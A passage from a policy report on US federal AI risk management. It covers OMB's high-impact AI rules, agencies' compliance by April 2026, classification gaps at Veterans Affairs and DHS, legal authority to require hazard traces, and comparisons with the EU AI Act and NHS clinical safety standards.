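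Many agencies explained these decisions by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this is hard to determine when software informs a person who then decides. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would be clearer, but it would also require agencies to assess many minor tools.

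In the opinion piece *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, objects that DHS avoids the stricter high-impact classification by arguing that a human reviews the AI's output. Under M-25-21, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The AI might be a minor factor if the reviewer relies on other evidence, but not if the reviewer usually accepts its suggestion, as radiologists often did in the mammogram experiment.

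The Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* analyses common uses of AI in hiring to show which are likely to be high-impact. Like other federal guidance, it leaves the decision to each agency, so two agencies could classify the same screening tool differently.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, but the agency should still follow the practices where practicable. People must be able to opt out where possible. OMB does not set a maximum number of people or months for a pilot.

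A chief AI officer can also waive a minimum practice for a particular system. The officer must first find in writing, based on a risk assessment, that following the practice would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons.

### What agencies did by the April 2026 deadline

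Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their inventories. The results that month varied widely:

| Agency | What it reported or published |
|---|---|
| Labor | Had one high-impact use, a program that removes personal information, and stated that it complied |
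| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the nine fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| NASA | Stated that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| EPA | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
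| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were versions of Microsoft's Copilot |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk levels |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, DHS | Had not published updated inventories |

The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had listed no high-impact uses, so they had none to bring into compliance.

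The deadline led some agencies to act. Veterans Affairs published details for 90 systems, and Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. But a completed inventory shows only that an agency answered the questions. NASA's entry was useful because it contradicted the agency's assurance that the right safeguards were in place.

Reclassification is harder to judge, because an outsider cannot tell whether a tool's new label is right without a list of what people use it for. Copilot may well be low-risk when scientists use it to tidy their emails, and changing its label would then correct an earlier mistake. It would be riskier if they used it to check the safety of laboratory equipment.

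Agencies rarely used waivers. One of the few, at the Department of Energy, excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so OMB's rules did not require that review.

### Two classifications for similar work at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, was piloting Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes. The department classified the scribe as high-impact and applied OMB's safeguards, including testing before deployment and human oversight.

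VA staff could also use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information, and the department classified neither as high-impact. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), a June report by the department's inspector general, found that staff were using them for much the same work as the scribe. Employees had shared 135 prompts through an internal app. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing medical notes and 17 for summarising patients' care.

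The fictional hospital had the same problem with its chat box. A missing allergy is equally dangerous whether the scribe or a chat tool leaves it out. If the department had started with the hazard "an AI-written note omits an allergy", it would have had to consider every tool staff used to write notes. It started with the tools instead, so only one of the three had safeguards.

VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that individual users were responsible. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool writes new text that can go straight into a patient's record, rather than finding existing pages. One leader told them that the guidance was to minimise bureaucracy and push risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". This is consistent with M-25-21, which calls for fewer bureaucratic requirements and for safeguards in proportion to the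 risk.

The same tool can reasonably have different classifications for different uses. The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and other documents, then checked the output against the originals. They judged this use not to be high-impact because AI was not the principal basis for their decisions.

#### What the department could not measure

The inspectors cite a study in which AI-written clinical text left out 3.5% of the sentences that contained relevant information, and 17% of those omissions were major. Multiplying the two gives a major omission in about 0.6% of relevant sentences. If omissions were independent, the chance that a note with 50 such sentences had at least one would be:

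1 − (1 − 0.006)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 26%

The study did not test VA's tools on VA's patients, so VA's rate could be much higher or lower. Testing before deployment could have provided an estimate.

VA's patient safety system receives about 180,000 incident reports a year, and the inspectors found no mention of AI in any of them. This is weak evidence that the tools were safe, because the system had no category for AI and the department could not identify which notes AI had helped write. Its patient safety centre had asked for a new category in 2025 but had not received a formal decision.

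After an early warning from the inspectors in January 2026, VA gave its patient safety staff a place on an AI assessment committee and began work on adding the category. It also accepted the report's three recommendations, one only in principle. They are to define which clinical uses are allowed, consider the scribe's safeguards for the chat tools, and add AI to patient safety monitoring. VA aims to complete all three by April 2027, a year after OMB's deadline.

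### Changes to the Homeland Security inventory

DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. By then it had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had generally completed the risk management fields, but had also changed several entries in ways that were hard to follow:

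- **Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity.** Customs and Border Protection decided that this tool was not high-impact after all. It gave no reason in the inventory and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed.
- **Consular Consolidated Database.** DHS also reclassified this tool, which officers use to screen visa applicants, but explained that its output was not a principal basis for any decision.
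- **License Plate Capture and Analysis.** Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved this tool back to a pilot, although it had been in operation since September 2025. ICE also deleted the safeguard fields, all of which had been marked "in-progress".
- **Answer Engine.** The Transportation Security Administration raised this screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards, but listed an appeal process as "not applicable".

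The deletions matter more than the new labels. If the travellers' identity tool is less dangerous than the agency first thought, its record should show which hazard the agency overestimated and why, as a well-kept hazard log would. OMB also requires agencies to publish a summary and justification when they decide that a use presumed to be high-impact is not.

The inventory can be more informative, as in the entry for ICE's live translation service, where DHS disclosed the supplier, the risks and the mitigations. But ICE had been using the service in immigration interviews since June 2025, a year before the inventory listed it as deployed.

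ICE also retired two high-impact uses. One was Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated non-citizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases continued. The other screened job applicants' résumés. We can't attribute either retirement to OMB's deadline without knowing ICE's reasons.

Outside assessments of DHS's reporting differ. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that GAO found the required information in the department's January inventory, although the entries gave little detail on how well immigration enforcement tools performed. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford concluded in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (October 2026) that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. GAO's review came before the April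 deadline and the July changes, so both conclusions could be correct.

DHS also updated its AI policy in October. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the policy, including its bans on certain uses. OMB's waiver provision is much narrower because it covers only the minimum practices and applies to one system at a time.

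### Missing test records at the IRS

A September 2026 report by the inspector general for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, covers the evidence behind high-impact AI (summarised in Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). IRS staff told the inspectors that they had checked whether the data suited each system. Of five cases, one had documents describing the testing procedures, and the other four had no testing documentation.

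An independent reviewer could not confirm whether staff had done the checks well for those four systems, and a new team could not repeat the tests after a change to the data or model. IRS officials acknowledged that better records would probably improve decisions about risk, but they had not made record-keeping a priority.

The IRS agreed to standardise its data checks and record the results. It also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact AI by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to comply or stop using such AI.

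## Who has the power to require a trace for an AI deployment

The inspectors who found test records missing at the IRS could recommend better records but could not order them. Who could order a trace depends on who would have to produce it:

| Who would produce the trace | Who could require it | Legal instrument | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A federal agency that uses AI | OMB, the agency's head or Congress | Memorandum, internal rule or statute | The agency has to stop using the AI |
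| A contractor that supplies AI | The agency that buys it | Contract term | Lost payment or a lost contract |
| The maker of a regulated product | FDA or the FAA | Regulation | No certification |
| A private infrastructure operator | A regulator with powers under a sector statute | Regulation, mandatory standard or licence | Fine or lost licence |

A single deployment can involve several of these. When a veterans' hospital buys a program that reads brain scans, the hospital comes under OMB's rules, its supplier is a contractor, and the program is a medical device.

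### Federal agencies that use AI

OMB could require a trace by adding a sentence to its memorandum on high-impact AI, M-25-21. Its authority comes mainly from the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, both printed as notes to the U.S. Code section *Responsibility of Director*.

The 2020 Act is mildly worded. It directs OMB to issue a memorandum that will "inform" agencies' policies, "recommend" ways to remove barriers to AI, and "identify best practices" for dealing with discrimination and unintended consequences. Each agency must then publish a plan to achieve consistency with the memorandum, unless it does not use AI and does not expect to.

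The 2022 Act directs OMB to make AI contracts align with that memorandum. It also lets OMB's director address any other relevant concern "to ensure appropriate use and protection of privacy and Government data and other information". If "appropriate use" refers to AI, the director could clearly require a trace. If it refers only to the use of data, the director could require one for hazards such as a leak of medical records, but perhaps not for a wrongly suspended benefit.

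During a 2023 consultation, one commenter doubted that OMB could order agencies to stop using AI that broke its rules. In response, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) bases this authority on both Acts and on OMB's older power to set binding policies for government information technology. The older power matters because the 2022 Act's provision on contracts and other concerns expires in December 2027. If OMB can order an agency to switch off a system, it can presumably also tell the agency how to organise a risk assessment, which is a much smaller demand.

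OMB can issue a memorandum quickly, but a later administration can withdraw it just as quickly. M-25-21 replaced its predecessor after about a year. In January 2026, OMB also rescinded two Biden-era memoranda on software security, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). But the idea of minimum practices for AI survived the change of administration. Friedler and Selbst's *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2026) traces both AI memoranda to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia.

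A statute would last longer, and Congress has already passed one that comes close to requiring a trace. The 2022 Act required agencies running four AI pilot projects to evaluate the risks and develop a mitigation plan "to address those risks". Among other things, the plan had to consider that the system might not perform as designed and that real data might differ from the training data. Congress could extend this duty to all high-impact AI and add requirements for evidence and residual risk.

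#### Stricter rules within an agency

An agency head could require a trace without waiting for OMB or Congress. OMB encourages agencies to develop their own practices beyond the minimum, so a cabinet secretary could order staff to keep a hazard log for every high-impact use.

An agency's leaders decide how firmly to apply its internal rules. Under the Department of Homeland Security's 2026 directive, the chief AI officer can waive any requirement. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Wilkinson that the officer can do so indefinitely, without an independent check by privacy or civil rights staff and without informing Congress or the public. But waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the officer could more easily waive a trace requirement the department created itself than one that came from OMB.

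Agencies also differ in how much they can do. The General Services Administration has an AI safety team that reviews potential high-impact uses, according to *Who Governs Government AI* (Langevin, 2026). The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., was still developing its procedures. A small agency like this might need outside help to analyse hazards, even if its leaders wanted to do so.

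#### Who could enforce the requirement

OMB has the most direct means of enforcement. Its director can order an agency to stop using AI and can use the budget process to hold agency heads accountable for information technology. But when commenters asked OMB to tie budget approvals to compliance with its AI rules, it declined to commit in advance. Requirements without firm enforcement have a poor record. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify the completion of fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI policies.

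Congress can question officials and restrict funding. Inspectors general and GAO can only recommend, and GAO's recommendation on the sector risk template was still open more than a year after its audit. Outsiders can complain to OMB, but OMB does not have to act. According to Lawfare, a coalition of civil society groups complained to OMB about government use of xAI's model Grok.

Courts are a limited route to requiring a trace. In a footnote to M-25-21, OMB states that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Someone who wrongly lost a disability benefit would therefore struggle to sue the agency over the missing trace alone, and would have to challenge the decision itself.

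The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside a final agency action that is arbitrary. If the agency knew that its fraud program made more errors for people with records from several states and never considered what to do about it, the claimant could argue that the agency had ignored an important part of the problem. The claimant could use the missing trace as evidence, but its absence would not itself be the legal violation.

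The claimant would first have to identify a "final agency action". A refusal of benefits after the last appeal would usually qualify, but the earlier decision to buy or configure the program might not. Government lawyers often contest this point. They reserved the objection in a case against the Treasury secretary, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). In a 2025 *Memorandum Opinion*, the same court let unions pursue some claims under the Act against the Department of Labor and other defendants. Both cases concerned access to government records, so neither settles how a court would treat a decision to deploy AI.

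Claimants can also rely on the Constitution. In 2016, a federal judge in Idaho ruled that the state's formula for setting disabled adults' Medicaid budgets violated their right to due process, partly because it was based on flawed data. The case shows that a court can examine how a benefits calculation works, although this formula was not AI.

A statute that required a trace would put claimants in a stronger position, because courts can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires. Congress would need to make the duty precise, for example by requiring the agency to record a mitigation or an acceptance decision for each hazard. A judge could check whether the agency had done that, but would have little to enforce if the statute only told agencies to "manage AI risks responsibly".

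For this group, OMB can legally require the same information from every agency while letting each keep its own template.

### Contractors that supply AI

An agency that rents a model has to use the contract to bind its supplier. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, applies to contracts that agencies advertised from 30 September 2025 and to older ones that they have extended since. Contracts for high-impact AI must ensure compliance with the minimum practices in M-25-21. Among other things, AI contracts must also:

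- let the agency regularly evaluate the system's performance and risks;
- give it the access and time it needs for independent tests, or provide for closely monitored tests by the supplier;
- describe the supplier's own testing procedures.

Agencies should require suppliers to provide the information needed to complete the impact assessment. The agency's purchasing team draws up an initial list of risks, but OMB does not require anyone to match those risks to mitigations.

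Updates are a weak point. OMB encourages but does not require agencies to make suppliers meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or return to the old version if the new one fails. It also leaves agencies to consider whether they want notice of new features. Without such terms, an agency may not learn that its test results are out of date.

#### The military precedent

*MIL-STD-882E* shows that a contract can require a full trace. The standard is not a law, but once a military contract requires it, its core sections become mandatory, even if the contract specifies none of its optional tasks.

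Those sections require a hazard tracking system that records each hazard, the accidents it could cause, its risk ratings, the mitigations considered and chosen, the checks on whether those mitigations reduced the risk, and the decisions to accept the remaining risk. The contractor and the government's project office have access to the system, and the government receives rights to use the data.

Defense Department policy also determines who can accept the risk. A program manager can accept a Medium or Low risk, but a Serious one goes to the program executive officer and a High one to the military service's acquisition chief. The contractor supplies much of the analysis, but a government official takes responsibility for the result. M-25-21 does not similarly tie the seniority of the official who accepts a risk to the level of that risk.

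A civilian agency could write similar terms. For the benefits agency's fraud program, the contract might divide the work like this:

| Part of the trace | Supplier's contribution | Agency's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Known types of valid claim that the program tends to flag | What happens to claimants when payments stop |
| Mitigation | A setting that makes the program flag fewer claims | Caseworker review before any suspension |
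| Evidence | Test results for each version | Tests on the agency's own past claims |
| Residual risk | Notice of changes that could affect the estimate | The estimate, and a named official's decision to accept it |

The supplier cannot complete the right-hand column because it does not know how many caseworkers the agency employs or how long appeals take. The agency needs the supplier's help to complete the left-hand column, so it should ask for that help before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

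The precedent has limits. A company that builds a missile for the Defense Department expects detailed safety terms and often has no other customer for that design, but a company that sells the same language model to millions of users may refuse to keep a hazard log for one agency. Federal purchasing rules also generally keep contracts for commercial products close to customary commercial terms, and an agency may need a waiver to depart from those terms.

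#### When the supplier withholds details

An agency can trace many hazards without seeing inside the model. If the agency has no access to the code, model or data, OMB requires it to test in other ways, such as sending queries to the system and studying the answers. The benefits agency could run 10,000 past claims through the program and count how many valid ones it flags. That count is useful evidence even if the supplier never explains how the program works.

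OMB's other suggestion is to give the supplier evaluation data and obtain the results. A supplier that has seen the 10,000 claims could tune the next version to them, deliberately or not, and the program would then do better on the test than on new claims. To avoid this risk, OMB recommends in M-25-22 that suppliers have no access to the data for independent evaluations. An agency that has to share its data should use fresh claims for each later test.

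An agency cannot verify everything a supplier says. For example, it cannot tell from the program's outputs whether the supplier trained it on enough records from people who have lived in several states. The agency can test the program separately on such people's claims and record the supplier's statement about the training data as an unverified assumption. If the supplier could change the model without notice, the agency should also log that as a hazard.

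Agencies have some power to demand documents. Under a separate OMB memorandum on political neutrality in AI, vendors must supply model or system cards, which summarize how a model works and performs. The cards must cover the training process, risk mitigation strategies and test scores, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. A list of mitigation strategies again leaves out the hazards, but an agency could ask which hazard each strategy addresses. The executive order behind the memorandum tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. The weights would add little to most traces, because a reviewer cannot read a safety requirement from them.

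OMB's M-25-22 also excludes AI within a common commercial product, such as spelling suggestions in a word processor, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally and by its own choice. Suppose a company that answers an agency's telephone calls starts using AI to summarise them, and a summary omits that a caller is about to be evicted. The agency may not know that AI was involved unless its contract requires the company to disclose it.

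Here too, each agency can legally attach its own template to a contract, but separate templates create extra work for suppliers. In the 2023 consultation, commenters asked for a common form that a supplier could fill in once for all agencies. OMB added plans for shared templates but rejected a central approval process like the one for cloud security, reasoning that AI risks depend on the use. A supplier could reuse its test results for each version, but each agency would still have to analyse the hazards of its own deployment.

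### Makers of regulated products

The FDA and the FAA can keep a product off the market or out of the air, so their requirements have more force than a contract term. How firmly they can demand a trace depends on whether they do so in a rule or in guidance.

To make a rule under a power that Congress gave it, an agency normally publishes a proposal, considers public comments and issues a final text. The rule binds both companies and the agency. Guidance describes how the agency interprets the law or what evidence it would like to see. FDA says its infusion pump guidance "does not operate to bind FDA or the public".

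Suppose a pump manufacturer submits test reports and a conventional risk file but no safety assurance case. FDA cannot reject the pump merely because the assurance case is missing. But it can ask how the manufacturer dealt with a particular hazard, and it can refuse clearance if the answers do not show that the pump is as safe and effective as an existing one. The manufacturer may therefore still have to supply most of a trace by answering FDA's questions.

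The FAA's central requirement, section 25.1309, is a rule, so the FAA can refuse to certify an airliner that does not comply. The FAA's advice on how to show compliance is guidance.

FDA's quality system regulation requires a documented risk management process but not the detailed trace in clause 4.5 of ISO 14971. FDA could propose a rule to add the trace for all manufacturers, which might take years. It could also use special controls, which bind the makers of one type of device. The special controls for software that flags urgent scans (21 CFR 892.2080) already require appropriate software documentation and list a device hazard analysis and a traceability analysis as examples. Makers of software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans are therefore closer to a binding trace requirement than makers of infusion pumps, although the guidance for pumps is much more detailed.

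#### Clinical AI outside device law

FDA can demand a trace only for products that count as devices. Since 2016, US law has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or similar patterns.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
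- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not have to rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026, FDA revised its guidance on these conditions. The 2022 version had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new guidance, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance does not change the statute, so FDA could reverse this enforcement policy without Congress.

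The boundary separates tools that may seem equally dangerous:

| Tool | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Flags possible bleeding on a brain scan | A device, because it analyses a medical image |
| Suggests an antibiotic to a doctor and shows the test results and guideline behind the suggestion | Outside device law if it meets all four conditions |
| Suggests an antibiotic directly to a patient | Does not qualify for this exclusion |
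| Drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record | Probably outside device law if it only records and summarises |

The fictional hospital's software is in the last row. It can cause a fatal allergic reaction by leaving out one line, but its supplier probably needs neither FDA's permission to sell it nor a risk file under device law, so the hospital would have to demand a trace in its contract. At a veterans' hospital, OMB or the department could also require one from the staff who deploy the software.

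FDA can bring some excluded software back under device law if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely. It must publish its findings and a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comments. This power could help after a pattern of injuries emerges, but FDA may have little evidence to act on if nobody records a tool's errors.

Another agency's template does not limit what FDA or the FAA can require. A purchasing agency can use its own template to ask for more information about a certified product, but the template cannot replace the regulator's requirements. Manufacturers can organise their risk files as they like, as long as the contents satisfy the regulator.

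### Private infrastructure operators

Most US water, power and communications companies have no duty to complete a federal AI risk template. The 17 assessments that GAO audited came from government agencies. Even if the agencies had linked every mitigation to a risk, no water company would have had to adopt any of those mitigations.

A 2021 law gives sector risk management agencies duties such as assessing risks, sharing information and coordinating with companies, but no general power to issue orders. President Biden's April 2024 National Security Memorandum 22 set out a wider programme of sector risk assessments and plans, and called for minimum security requirements. The Trump administration has paused that work. DHS told GAO that it did not expect final guidance before June 2026, and that agencies would then need more time to plan and carry it out.

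The pause delays the main process through which agencies might have developed a common trace for infrastructure. It leaves in place the powers that Congress granted, which vary greatly by sector.

**Water.** Under a 2018 law, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks every five years, including risks to computers and other automated systems. They must also prepare an emergency plan that incorporates the findings, and that link between findings and plan is part of a trace. They must certify to the EPA that they have done this work, but they do not have to submit the assessment. The law covers malicious acts and natural hazards, so the assessment would cover an AI controller that adds too much chlorine because a hacker altered it, but might not cover one that makes the same error without any tampering.

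In March 2023, the EPA tried to go further by telling states, in a memorandum, to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states and two water industry groups challenged the memorandum, arguing in part that the EPA had imposed a new rule without following the required procedure. A federal appeals court suspended it in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. A similar memorandum requiring water companies to keep hazard logs would probably face the same challenge.

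**Electricity.** The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has much stronger powers over the high-voltage grid. It can direct the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the industry's standards body, to draft a reliability standard on a specific issue. Once the commission approves the standard, grid operators have to follow it or risk fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day. A standard could require them to trace hazards from AI that balances supply and demand. It could not cover a chatbot that gives customers wrong advice about their bills, because it does not affect the grid's reliability.

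The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each nuclear power plant and can refuse or amend a licence on safety grounds. It could require a trace for AI with a safety function without relying on the DHS template.

For this group, the obstacle is a lack of authority to require a trace, which even a perfect template would not fix. Where a sector statute gives a regulator enough power, the regulator can specify what a trace must contain and let each company choose its own format.

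### How the EU AI Act differs

The EU's AI Act requires part of the trace across many sectors. Under Article 9(5), both the residual risk "associated with each hazard" and the system's overall residual risk must be acceptable. The article covers high-risk AI, which includes safety components in water, gas and electricity supply, as well as many systems for hiring, policing and public benefits.

The duty falls mainly on the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. ISO 14971 sets almost the same order. To judge the residual risk of each hazard, a provider has to list the hazards and work out how its mitigations affect them, so Article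 9(5) requires much of a trace even though it does not use the word.

Providers do not have to comply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI in regulated products. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The rules largely exclude aircraft because the EU regulates them through aviation law.

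Article 9 also leaves providers considerable discretion. The Act defines "risk" but not "hazard", so one provider might list "inaccurate output" while another lists 30 specific errors. The Act does not set a level of acceptable risk. Providers of most listed systems can assess their own compliance before sale. Regulators can later demand the documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of a provider's duties.

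Article 9 also does not cover everything a public agency would want to trace, because it deals only with risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a benefits office has too few caseworkers to review the program's flags, the provider can warn about the danger but cannot hire more staff. For many high-risk systems, Article 27 separately requires public bodies that use them to assess the effects on fundamental rights, including specific risks of harm and the bodies' arrangements for human oversight.

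The Act lets a provider that already manages risks under another EU law combine the two processes. A manufacturer, for example, could extend its existing hazard log instead of starting a second one.

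## How a trace requirement could work across different templates

A central body such as OMB can make agencies' risk records more consistent by issuing one form for every agency to fill in, or by listing the information that each agency's own form must contain.

A single shared form makes records easier to compare and lets a computer check them for gaps. Suppliers have to learn it only once, and small agencies do not have to design their own. But a mistake in the form affects everyone who uses it, as happened when DHS's template for critical infrastructure left out links between mitigations and risks.

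If the rule specifies only what a trace must contain, each agency can choose its own layout, as medical device manufacturers can under ISO 14971. One agency could keep its trace in a database and another in a spreadsheet, and an inspector could ask both the same questions. Comparing risk ratings across agencies would be harder because one agency's "moderate" might be another's "low", so each would have to publish definitions of its ratings.

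OMB already uses both methods in M-25-21. It supplies templates for agencies' AI strategies and compliance plans, but for impact assessments it lists the topics to cover and lets each agency choose the format. A trace requirement could be added to that list.

### A minimum record

Nine items are enough for a basic trace. The table fills them in for one hazard at the fictional hospital where AI drafts discharge summaries. The last column shows what M-25-21 would already require if a federal hospital used the same software.

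| Item | Entry for the hospital | What M-25-21 already requires |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identifier | H-07: a signed summary omits a drug allergy | Nothing |
| Cause | The AI drops the allergy and nobody notices, or nobody entered it in the record | Nothing for each hazard |
| Harm | Serious or fatal allergic reaction | Potential impacts, chiefly on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties |
| Mitigation | Automatic check; clinician's review | Planned measures, not matched to hazards |
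| Evidence | Dated test of the check and the clinicians together, on the current model | Testing of the system before deployment, then monitoring |
| Residual risk | Expected harms a year, with a range and the assumptions behind it | Nothing |
| Owner | Software manager for the check; senior ward doctor for the review | Nothing for each mitigation |
| Acceptance | Medical director's signature and reasons | One signature for the whole use |
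| Review date | In six months, or sooner if the supplier changes the model | A schedule for the whole use, and reassessment after significant modifications |

Four items are missing: the identifier, the cause, the residual risk and the owner. Agencies already record something for the other five, but mostly for the system as a whole. Adding the identifier would let agencies keep most of their existing paperwork. If "H-07" appears beside the mitigation, on the test report and above the signature, a reviewer can reassemble the trace even when those documents are kept in three different offices.

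The wording on harm also needs attention, because OMB counts effects on human health and safety when it defines high-impact AI but names only privacy, civil rights and civil liberties in its instructions for describing potential impacts. A hospital could therefore follow the instructions closely without mentioning a physical harm such as an allergic reaction.

OMB could put the whole requirement in one sentence: "For each hazard, give an identifier, the causes, the possible harm, each mitigation and its owner, the evidence that it works, the residual risk, who accepted that risk, and the next review date." Agencies would also need a rule for gaps. If nobody can estimate the residual risk, staff should write "unknown" and explain why, so that the official who signs knows what they are accepting. A reviewer would still have to ask how the agency looked for hazards.

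### Britain's standards for makers and users of health software

The National Health Service in England has had standards of this kind since 2009. DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy them. Under both, a clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in digital safety, oversees the risk assessment. The work produces a hazard log and a clinical safety case.

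Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, explain that a manufacturer can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each customer has to write one for its own circumstances. The fictional hospital's supplier would cover how often the AI omits allergies, while the hospital would cover whether its clinicians have time to read the drafts. According to NHS guidance, a manufacturer can keep its ISO 14971 file private but must give the deploying organisation its DCB0129 safety case report.

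NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that organisations only have to "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which date from 2018. This means they must take the standards into account, which is a weaker duty than having to comply. People often assume the standards have more legal force. Oskrochi and colleagues, for example, describe them as legal requirements and write that NHS organisations must not buy or deploy a product without the relevant safety case.

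The standards rest on section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. An amendment to that section, in force since 7 July 2025, replaces "have regard to" with "must comply", and another, in force since 5 February 2026, allows standards to bind IT suppliers directly. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards. Until then, Britain offers a good model for dividing the work between makers and deployers, but not for making them do it.

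#### AI scribes

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies the standards to AI scribes. Under the guidance, a hospital should appoint a clinical safety officer, write a DCB0160 safety case and hazard log, plan how to monitor the tool, and obtain the supplier's safety case report. Its example hazards include a tool mistaking a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. It also advises hospitals to collect their own monitoring data instead of relying on the supplier's.

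Pilots have to follow the same rules and can last no more than four months, whereas M-25-21 exempts them and sets no time limit.

The safety standards apply whether or not a scribe counts as a medical device. This became more important on 29 July 2026, when the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, published guidance on these tools. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the regulator, explains that tools can fall outside device law if they only transcribe and summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. Hospitals remain responsible for deploying them safely. The letter also advises hospitals to secure contract rights to audit compliance and manage changes, including updates to the AI model.

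NHS England's guidance points out that language-model plug-ins for existing software can also work as scribes, so a hospital that follows it should assess a tool by what it does. Veterans Affairs, by contrast, applied safeguards to its official scribe but not to the chat tools its staff used for similar notes.

#### How many organisations comply

Most of the NHS's digital tools appear to lack the two required safety cases. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, and 178 of them reported 14,747 deployments. Where organisations supplied data on safety cases, 17% of deployments had both, 13% had one and 70% had neither.

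The study concludes that more than 10,000 deployments lack documented assurance. It appears to reach that number by applying the 70% rate to all 14,747 deployments, although the organisations that gave enough data to calculate full compliance had only 9,292. Organisations also seem to have counted differently: one hospital trust reported 1,115 deployments, while three reported only three each, which is implausibly few for a modern hospital. Even so, the shortfall is too large to be explained by counting errors. The study measured only whether the documents existed, so it cannot establish how good they were or whether patients were harmed where they were missing.

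BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* describes the researchers' follow-up work, published in August 2026, which found that hospital trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers on average. Trusts averaged 107 deployments in the earlier study, so each full-time officer would have about 82. At 220 working days a year, that is less than three days a year for each deployment, and many officers also have other duties.

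The researchers blame poor understanding of the standards, weak governance, ineffective checks and adding the safety officer's job to someone's existing role. Nobody monitors compliance centrally, and some organisations could not answer the original request because they had no register of their digital tools. The researchers want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, to enforce the standards.

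The US government would start with an advantage because its agencies already publish inventories of their AI, which OMB could use to pick systems to inspect.

#### The latest review

NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards between January and July 2025. All of them wanted clinical risk management to stay mandatory, and none found another standard that could replace the current ones. The groups widely supported stricter requirements for riskier products and more flexibility elsewhere. They also considered the standards inadequate on AI and the compliance arrangements too weak.

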